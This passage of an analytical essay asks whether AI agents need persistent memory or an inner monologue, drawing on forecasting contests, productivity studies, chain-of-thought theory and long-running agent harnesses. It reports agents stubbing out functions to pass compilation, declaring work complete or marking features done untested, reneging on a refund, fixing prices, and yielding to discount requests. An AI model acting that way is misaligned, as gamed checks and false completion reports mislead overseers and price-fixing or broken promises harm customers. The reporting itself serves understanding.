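The commentator Ramez Naam criticizes METR's chart more harshly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the chart suggests. He writes that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. Naam blames the messiness of real work. Employees' unwritten knowledge may explain some of that messiness, but so may vague goals and slow feedback, and his comparison does not separate their effects.

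### Forecasting

Complex decisions are harder to score than software, because people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Forecasting is an important part of such decisions, and forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professional forecasters above every AI model, and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027.

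On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

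AI forecasting bots are mostly ordinary LLMs with a scaffold that guides them through research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of a bot from the company FutureSearch, which was asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents (further model runs with their own assignments) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%. It looked up the facts, so it did not need to have followed the subject for years.

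The Cup runs for about four months and gives the most points to entrants whose forecasts are closest to the truth for longest, so they have to revise their forecasts as news comes in. A system can do this without memory if a scaffold puts the same question to a new session every morning and that session reads the latest news. Hindustan Times does not report what records Liang's bot kept, so his victory does not prove that a bot with no memory at all can win.

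Forgetting can even be an advantage when developers are improving a forecasting bot. Hindustan Times describes how companies give a bot only the data available before some past event, change its instructions and see whether its forecast improves. They can repeat this as often as they like, whereas a person can't forget how an election turned out. The developers learn from the results and the bot starts afresh, much as Drexler separates learning from use.

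Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) discusses the objection that models lack the feel for how things tend to go that people get from experience. Its author, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, gives this objection less weight than he used to. He thinks people often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long, and that an AI can do a week's analysis in half an hour. The Forecasting Research Institute has also found AI about level with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. He still compares tournament results to exhibition matches, though. The Cup tournament does not necessarily attract the world's best forecasters, and nobody has had time to test AI properly on questions that take years to resolve.

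Businesses already pay for AI forecasts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic has customers who use its forecasts in trading, and it supplies a large American firm with scenarios for how that firm's sector might be regulated.

Deciding what to do requires predicting what will happen under each option. The wholesaler wants to know how likely a customer is to pay *if* she extends his credit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still rated it below top human forecasters. No website records how this customer behaved the last time he was short of cash, though a bot could use that history if she supplied it. The tournaments are good evidence that models can reason about public events without having lived through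 them, but weaker evidence about decisions that depend on private history.

### From tasks to firms

If AI can do so many tasks, firms that use it should produce much more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that colleagues review before accepting it.

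The company reached that point in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then AI had written about 90% of pull requests. Not all of the increase was due to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

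Some learning evidently took place on the job, although the models' weights were frozen. The developers may have become better at using the tools, and newer models replaced older ones during the study. He and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the new models, and they warn that productive developers may simply use AI more. Still, the pattern is consistent with people doing the learning that the software lacks.

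Review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure misses many defects. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how much the added code was worth.

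One result does suggest that missing context limits AI's usefulness. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Old code tends to contain decisions that nobody wrote down, which would put a model with no memory of earlier work at a disadvantage. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may suit the models better, and He and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations.

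The gap between individual and company speedups is wider at Anthropic, where staff use the company's own models to develop new ones. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises what METR found during almost three months there in 2026. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

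METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and a faster employee doesn't make a whole company equally fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of the work 12 times and leaves the rest as it was. The overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/12)

which equals 2 when *f* is about 55%. So even if the polls were right, the remaining 45% of the work could hold the company to double speed. The formula gives no clue why that remainder is slow. It might require memory, but it might also consist of waiting for computers to finish experiments or for people to decide what to try next. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before publication, so outsiders can't examine the causes for themselves.

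### Newcomers and maintainers

A small experiment by Kwa and colleagues comes closer to measuring the value of accumulated context. The people whose times define METR's horizons are skilled but mostly new to the material. To see how much that unfamiliarity matters, Kwa and colleagues took real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the maintainers, who knew the code, with outside contractors. Maintainers also scored the results, giving 1 to a fix they could accept as it stood, 0.75 to one with trivial flaws and 0.25 to one that needed changes first.

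| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Difference | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| 5 min | 69 min (on a slight variant) | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as a slowdown of 5 to 18 times. By context they mean information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts don't know. For example, a maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, know where in the code to look, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

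The AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. One problem required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes, and the agents failed at it in some 30 attempts. They were weak in a different place from the contractors, who often didn't know the tools. The models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the code. (They were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all long superseded.)

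METR designed the main tasks behind its time horizons to need little context, so that newcomers and AI could compete on equal terms. An employer, however, compares the AI with the person who already has the job. If newcomers also took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced employees on longer work, an agent with a 16-hour time horizon would have an even chance of completing in-house tasks that take an experienced employee between about 50 minutes and 3 hours.

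But it may not hold. The ratios in the table vary more than threefold, while the differences are all between 64 and 93 minutes. We would expect this if newcomers spent about 80 minutes finding their way around, whatever the task's length, and then worked at nearly the maintainers' speed. If so, a 16-hour task for a newcomer would take a maintainer more than 14 hours, and context would hardly matter for long tasks. Context could also matter more for long tasks, since they may draw on more of what an insider knows. We can't tell which is right from four comparisons, all on problems that took maintainers 20 minutes or less.

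Even the larger ratio would not show that the work strictly needs memory, because three of the four contractors produced acceptable fixes without having seen the code before. They took at least 14 times as long, though, which is evidence that a worker with context costs less, at least on short jobs. Whether an AI must accumulate the context itself depends partly on where that context is stored. Much of what the maintainers knew about the code was available for anyone to read, and a model reads faster than a contractor. But their knowledge of what the organisation would prefer may not have been written down anywhere.

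## Does complex reasoning need an inner monologue?

The claim that reasoning needs an inner monologue can mean two things. One is that solving hard problems requires working through intermediate steps in order. The other is that a capable mind needs a stream of words running throughout its life, like the one that seems to continue when the bookkeeper is on her way home. There is strong evidence for the first claim, at least for today's LLMs, and very little for the second.

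### Serial steps in a single pass

Suppose an amount in the wholesaler's ledger looks wrong. The entry corrects an earlier entry, which corrects one before that, and the original mistake is twenty corrections back. All the entries are in the model's context, but it has to look up each one to find out which to look up next.

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, in which each layer uses what the layer below it produced at the current position in the text and at earlier ones. A result from layer 10 can go to layer 11 but never back to layer 3. Longer text gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. If each layer could do one look-up, a twelve-layer model could follow a chain of entries for twelve steps and would have to guess the rest.

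Writing removes this limit, because the next forward pass reads the new token from the first layer up. The model can look up one entry, write down its number and look up the next entry in the next pass. Following twenty references this way takes about twenty passes, and a longer chain only requires more passes.

A model that writes nothing down could still take a shortcut. In one round, it looks up the entry that each entry corrects and copies that earlier entry's reference, so every entry now points two steps back. Three more rounds extend this to four, eight and sixteen steps, and a fifth covers all twenty. A deep network might therefore manage twenty look-ups. But longer trails need more rounds, the number of layers is fixed, and training may never find the shortcut.

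Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They count the longest sequence of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, with *T* tokens of text, the count is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

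This gives 11,522 for about a thousand tokens and 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts, which is 128 times as long. The extra text adds only about 1% to the depth. (A single look-up can use up many of these operations, so the model cannot take anything like 11,000 steps of reasoning.)

### What written steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve if the number of tokens it writes before answering grows with the length of the input.

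| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a parallel circuit of fixed depth can solve, which probably excludes finding out whether one point in a network leads to another |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to *n* | Also anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading the input once |
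| A power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of *n* |

The last row covers most of what people use computers for, although Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that a transformer with no limit on the length of its chain can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer.

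Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for logic circuits. A transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Even a very shallow model could learn the first, adding numbers on a clock face, without a chain of thought, because the work can be done in parallel. The other three were combining a series of reorderings, squaring a number repeatedly and working out the output of a circuit. On these, fairly shallow models succeeded with a chain of thought, while models without one needed great depth or failed.

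These proofs are about what a transformer could compute with the right weights, and training may not find those weights. The negative results also rely on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, and they apply to inputs that grow without limit. They don't rule out that a particular LLM could check a particular month's accounts in one pass. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also uses the limit on serial depth to argue against relying on in-context learning, which is a separate dispute.)

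### How much models solve without writing

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, compared the theory with real models. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If someone deletes a model's chain of thought and makes it answer at once, they prove that

accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the chain − ceiling

In one of their tasks, a model reads a list of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and has to give the final one. On long lists, a model that doesn't write down intermediate orientations can do no better than guessing, which is right about 1 time in 60. Small transformers that learned to write down the orientation after each rotation were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced this writing with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained to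 answer without writing could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A layer can evidently handle more than one rotation, but each model still has a limit.

He and colleagues also gave the puzzle in words to Qwen3 models, which are general-purpose, open-weight LLMs. The prompt included a table of what each rotation does to each orientation, so the task was a series of look-ups like the one in the ledger. When it could write out a chain of thought, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was right 62% of the time on four rotations and 29% on eight. On longer lists, no model exceeded 7.5% even with its full chain of thought. Without one, none exceeded 3% at any length.

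He and colleagues say that all their results match the theory exactly. But the architecture can't explain why these models failed at four rotations, since a network with only eight layers followed about 110 after training on the task. Without writing out the steps, the Qwen models did equally badly on versions of the puzzle that a circuit of fixed depth can solve at any length. More likely, their training never taught them to solve such puzzles without writing out the steps.

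Mathematics is closer to the work people want from LLMs. Deleting the chain of thought lowered four open models' scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. It lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, by 82 points. Some of this loss may reflect models' lack of practice at answering immediately, but the models also used the chains to work out their answers. When the researchers kept only the first half of each chain on the AIME, the model got 33% right, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. If the model had known its answers from the start, cutting the chain should have lowered its score much less.

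The models could still solve 13% to 33% of MATH-500 without a chain of thought, and the largest did best. Larger models solved more problems in a single pass, but the share of problems that required a chain of thought stayed roughly constant across sizes. The leading commercial models of late 2026 are much stronger than these and may well do more in a single pass. If they do, extra serial depth is probably not the main reason. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the depth of open models between readable steps has grown only slowly in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers.

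A model that doesn't write out its reasoning can fail at even two steps if it has to retrieve both facts from its weights. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts without writing out the reasoning. A similar test would teach a model which company supplies a firm and which bank that company uses, then ask which bank the firm's supplier uses. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real. So these models could reason without writing out the steps, but not reliably.

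### Reasoning without words

A model's intermediate reasoning steps do not have to be words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, which feeds the list of numbers from the model's last layer straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. These numbers can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore those steps together before settling on one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of searching.

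*Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) points out that models did worse in mathematics when they reasoned in their internal numbers rather than in words. One difficulty is that there are no examples of correct internal reasoning to learn from, whereas a model can learn written reasoning from people's worked solutions. The paper tries reinforcement learning instead of training on examples.

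Coconut still needs serial steps. A paper by He and colleagues shows that any fixed number of wordless steps has the same limit, so harder serial problems need more of them. Filler tokens don't help with such problems, because they hold no result that the model can use in the next step. The model needs a way to feed each result into the next step, and written words are one way that people can also read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if nobody can interpret the wordless steps, the longest stretch of hidden reasoning grows in proportion to the number of those steps. Developers who want to check how a model reached its answer therefore have a reason to keep its reasoning in words.

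Ordinary LLMs also seem to use something like unspoken words within a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, looked inside its Claude models for concepts that a model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did so. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ

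Here *h*ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, and *h*final is the list at the last layer, from which the model produces its next token. The average covers the current and later positions in a thousand texts. *J*ℓ estimates how a small change at layer ℓ would alter the model's later output, so the researchers can use it to turn that layer's numbers into a ranked list of words. When they asked a model to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer.

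When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They compare the representations to a global workspace, which one theory of the brain describes as a small store of information that many specialised processes can use. Dehaene and Naccache questioned an Anthropic researcher while the work was under way, and the study changed partly in response (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026).

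This is some evidence that LLMs do their harder silent reasoning in a form close to words. But the method looks for content the model could output as words, and it mainly finds concepts that fit into a single token, so it could miss reasoning in other forms. Unlike a monologue, the workspace operates within one forward pass and cannot send results back to earlier layers, so it doesn't remove the limit on serial steps.

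### People who report little inner speech

People's inner speech varies a great deal, even though the idea that a mind needs a continuous monologue usually comes from humans. In *Inner Speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) reviewed the research and concluded that inner speech seems to serve significant functions despite this variation.

*Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering verbal material for a short time and at judging whether words rhymed. The study found no difference between the groups in switching between tasks, although earlier work had suggested that people use words to remind themselves which task comes next. It also found no difference in how categories influenced their perceptual judgements.

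The weaknesses are therefore in tasks that involve holding words or their sounds in mind. A bookkeeper with little inner speech might find it harder to remember a supplier's instructions while she looks for a pen, but she could then write them down. The study had fewer than a hundred participants, so it could have missed small differences on other tasks, and it did not measure job performance.

Some of these people may also have more inner speech than they realise. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the differences between the groups but disputes that some people have no inner speech at all. Both sides cite studies that sample people's experience, and a later commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, disputes how they use that method. The case against a constant monologue doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires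 only that people can think well with much less inner speech than others have.

### Which work needs a monologue

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Determining that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. AlphaFold 2 has no inner monologue, but it feeds its draft structure back through the network several times, so it uses intermediate steps without putting them into words. Its range of work is far narrower than a bookkeeper's, but it shows that some valuable tasks that are very hard for people don't require an inner monologue.

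Some office tasks don't need intermediate steps. He and colleagues discuss Jev, a 2026 model that answers in one pass by giving a probability for each possible answer. Its intended uses include classifying text and routing requests. Assigning an expense to the right account is similar, and in routine cases a chain of thought would probably add cost but little benefit.

When a model traces a mistake through a ledger, each look-up depends on the last. Today's LLMs generally need to write out intermediate steps during such work, and to write more as the trail gets longer. An agent could instead write a short program to follow the references, then read only the result. It is less clear how much a model needs to write for a decision such as whether to give a late-paying customer more credit, because it may be able to weigh many of the facts in parallel. Nobody has established how much office work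 consists of steps that must be done in order.

In all these cases, the need for a monologue ends with the task. An agent that has traced the mistake doesn't need to keep reasoning in words while it waits for the next invoice, though it may need to leave a note about what it found.

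## Can a long task be done by a series of short-lived sessions?

An agent can probably reconcile one month's accounts within a single context window, but a job that lasts a year produces far more text than the window can usefully hold. Developers therefore split long jobs into many sessions and save what later sessions will need. This already works for some very large projects. How far this approach can go depends on how much information is lost at each hand-off and how many mistakes the sessions leave uncorrected. A long job might also need the same worker throughout for reasons unrelated to memory.

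### How an agent carries on after its context is full

Suppose the wholesaler asks an agent to go through last year's accounts and correct every mistake. With current tools, the work might go like this:

1. The first session lists everything the job involves, such as one line per month for each bank account, and starts a progress file. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) describes a set-up of this kind that Anthropic built for coding agents.
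2. The agent starts on January. Instead of loading every invoice, it keeps a list of file names and opens each file when it needs it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this "just in time" retrieval. It is slower than having the data ready, but it leaves more of the context free.
3. If a question requires a lot of reading, the agent starts a sub-agent with an empty context. The sub-agent might read tens of thousands of tokens of emails from one supplier and report back in 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The coordinating agent never sees the rest.
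4. As the context fills up, the scaffold deletes the raw results of old searches. If that doesn't free enough space, it uses compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise its history, keeping decisions and unsolved problems, and then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently.
5. Before the session ends, the agent updates the progress file and saves its work with version control, which is software that keeps every earlier version of a set of files along with a note about each change.
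6. The next session reads the progress file and the latest changes, checks that the accounts still balance and takes the next unfinished line from the list. If an earlier session broke something, it can restore an older version.

*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's work, describes how agents fail without these aids. Some try to do everything at once and run out of context halfway, leaving the work unfinished and undocumented. In other cases, a later session sees how much is finished and declares the whole project complete. These failures come from missing information, and a list of unfinished items largely prevents the second. Agents also mark features as complete without testing them properly, but memory wouldn't help there, because the session only has to run the test.

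Compaction is risky because nobody can be sure which details will matter later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a partial remedy, in which the scaffold keeps a complete log of events outside the context and the agent can fetch any part of it. The agent can then recover a detail that the summary left out, but only if it suspects the detail exists.

Some of these aids go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when close to its context limit, so Anthropic had the scaffold restart it with a clean context. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the restarts became useless.

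### The arithmetic of long work

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula for how long a task a model can complete. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that the steps are independent and that one error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ, and the longest task that the model completes with probability *s* has

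*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

steps. At even odds, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the longest task ten times as long.

Hand-offs add another source of failure. If each one preserves everything important with probability *q*, and there are *h* of them, the chance of success is

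*p*ⁿ × *q*ʰ

If each hand-off between sessions works 95% of the time, ten hand-offs will all work only about 60% of the time. A 693-step task with 99.9% accuracy per step would succeed about 50% of the time without hand-offs, but only about 30% of the time with these ten.

These results look discouraging mainly because the formula assumes that no errors are corrected. If a check finds and repairs a share *c* of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). A check that repairs 90% of errors raises accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, which extends the task as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many errors. Similarly, if the next session compares its notes with the files and repairs 80% of the losses, each hand-off succeeds 99% of the time, and ten in a row succeed about 90% of the time.

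Bookkeeping is well suited to a series of short sessions because each session can check the ledger against the bank statement. A decision to give a customer more credit can't be checked in a comparable way for months. The notes passed between sessions also need checking, since an incorrect note can mislead every later session. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) therefore lists "repairable memory" among the requirements for long-running agents.

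### Whether fresh starts help

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether steps are independent. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy on each turn would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

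To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it also affected larger models. It disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In this experiment, deleting the history made the other models more reliable by reducing self-conditioning, although their task needed only the latest total.

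Reasoning models can go much further. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% success, which implies about one mistake per 10,000 additions if its mistakes were independent. (It was the leading model in the test in 2025, so newer ones may well exceed this.)

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the same idea to the METR tasks used to measure time horizons. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fits the data well. An agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. Under this model, the agent's chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already been working, so replacing it with a fresh session doesn't make failure more likely, as long as the hand-off is perfect.

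Ord later changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

0.5^((*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *h* is again the 50% time horizon. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted that the rate probably falls.

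If the rate falls because an agent becomes familiar with the task as it works, a new session has to start again at the early stage, when failure is most likely. The table applies the formula to a task four times as long as the agent's time horizon, assuming perfect hand-offs.

| Failure rate as a session goes on | Success in one session | Success in four sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (*k* = 0.6) | 20% | 6% |
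| Stays constant (*k* = 1) | 6% | 6% |
| Rises (*k* = 1.5) | 0.4% | 6% |

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we cannot tell from curves like Hamilton's which row is right. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are much harder than others. The agent tends to fail the hard ones early, so the tasks still in progress are mostly easy, and the average failure rate seems to fall even though the rate within each task never changes. Splitting such tasks into sessions would make no difference.

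Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If an agent that completes half of its tasks has an even chance on each, it would succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them. If it always passes the same half and always fails the rest, it would succeed twice in a row on half of them. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's attempts at a METR task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

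Using such data from an earlier release of METR's results, Zhao finds evidence that the failure rate of five frontier models doesn't fall during a task. In the newer release, whether it falls depends on how METR obtained the human times. The results could also mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which measured reliability step by step, reports that failure becomes more likely as agents go on. So the case that an agent loses something valuable by restarting is weaker than Hamilton's curve suggests, but no experiment here compares one long session with several short ones on the same real work.

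### Why long projects go wrong

The largest success so far is the translation of Bun, a toolkit that many programmers use to run JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate the 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, so he is not a neutral source. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic uses the Rust version in its product.

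Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Before they started, he spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide that every copy could read. For each file, one copy then wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and another made the corrections. The lack of shared memory was an advantage in this design. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, because Sumner thought a copy would be biased towards accepting its own work.

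Several things went wrong, mostly for reasons other than memory. Early on, the copies used version-control commands that interfered with one another's work, until Sumner banned the commands. When he told the copies to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He stopped this by adding a rule for the reviewers.

He lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran an instruction inside a check, but Rust left the whole check, including the instruction, out of the released program. Two reviewers had checked every line and missed this. If two reviewers each catch 90% of errors independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 10% do. Copies of one model seem likely to share some blind spots.

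One fault does look like a failed hand-off. A copy had set a size limit to 64 as a temporary value, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the right number. The comment survived, but no later session acted on it, so the maximum number of long file names that Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded it.

Bun was unusually suitable for short sessions because the old code specified exactly what the new code should do, and Bun's test suite made over a million checks. Sumner also watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when he noticed problems. The project is good evidence that no single AI has to work on a long task from start to finish, although this one had a human involved throughout.

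Agents do much worse when the requirements change along the way. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write a program and then repeatedly extend it as new requirements arrive. The best of 15 agents passed 14.8% of the 196 stages, and none solved any of the 36 problems in full. The agents' code was 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 human projects, and its structure had decayed twice as much.

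The agent still has its earlier code at every stage. It may have lost the reasons behind its choices, but it could also have made poor choices because it didn't know what it would have to add later. Each stage then builds on the code from the previous one. Orlanski and colleagues found that human code also got worse over time, but less often and to a lesser degree. Open-source projects often change contributors, so good design and regular tidying may matter more here than keeping the same worker.

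Running a business is a different test because it has no final version to deliver. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job is easy, but the agents' performance often got worse over time. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck on irrelevant concerns. These breakdowns did not cluster around the time when the context filled up, which suggests that running out of memory was not the main cause.

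The successor, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run, but its context holds only 69,000, and the scaffold trims it automatically. That output would fill the context about 900 to 1,400 times. The agent can keep notes and set reminders.

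Agents with this small context still ran the business profitably. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017 and Gemini 3 with $5,478. The reported faults were in Claude's conduct. It promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters", and it fixed prices with a competitor. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in a version with competing machines. But an agent could forget a lot and still make money. As *AutoVend* (2026) points out, a final balance reveals little about why an agent did well or badly.

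Real shops have been harder to run. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs began in mid-2025, a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in an Anthropic office. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first because of discounts and other errors. According to Anthropic, staff talked Claudius into the discounts. It said it would stop, then offered them again within days. Claudius may have forgotten what it said, but an agent that gives in to whoever is asking would do the same even if it could still see its earlier statement.

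Futurism describes a similar trial in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. A better record of earlier purchases would not obviously have prevented these purchases. The agents needed better judgement about what a kiosk should buy, or more willingness to refuse people who wanted free things.

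### What it would cost to keep everything in context

Developers could avoid hand-offs by making the context window long enough for the whole job. The length needed varies by job. For example, a bookkeeper who reads, hears or writes 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech, for eight hours a day would handle about 1.5 million words in a month of 21 working days. That is about 2 million tokens, which even the old Gemini 1.5 Pro could have held.

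Agents get through text faster. The Bun project produced 690 million tokens in 11 days with at most about 64 copies running at once, so each copy averaged at least about a million tokens a day. At that rate, an agent would fill a 2-million-token context window in two days, and a month's work would come to around 30 million tokens.

The computation a context requires grows faster than its length. In a standard transformer, every token can draw on every other, so *n* tokens form *n*² pairs. Two million tokens in one context form 4 trillion pairs. Split into twenty sessions of 100,000, they form 200 billion, a twentieth as many. A person's year, taken as 24 million tokens, would form 576 trillion pairs in one context.

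These pairs account for only part of the computation, and some newer models use kinds of attention that need less computation. Sinha and colleagues found that one such model, Qwen3-Next, did better on their addition task than larger models that use only standard attention.

An agent also rereads its context each time it acts. Providers can make this cheaper by storing some of the earlier computation. Although Sumner had divided the work into short contexts, the Bun agents still reread about 72 billion stored tokens, more than 100 for every token they wrote. The whole project cost around $165,000 at standard prices.

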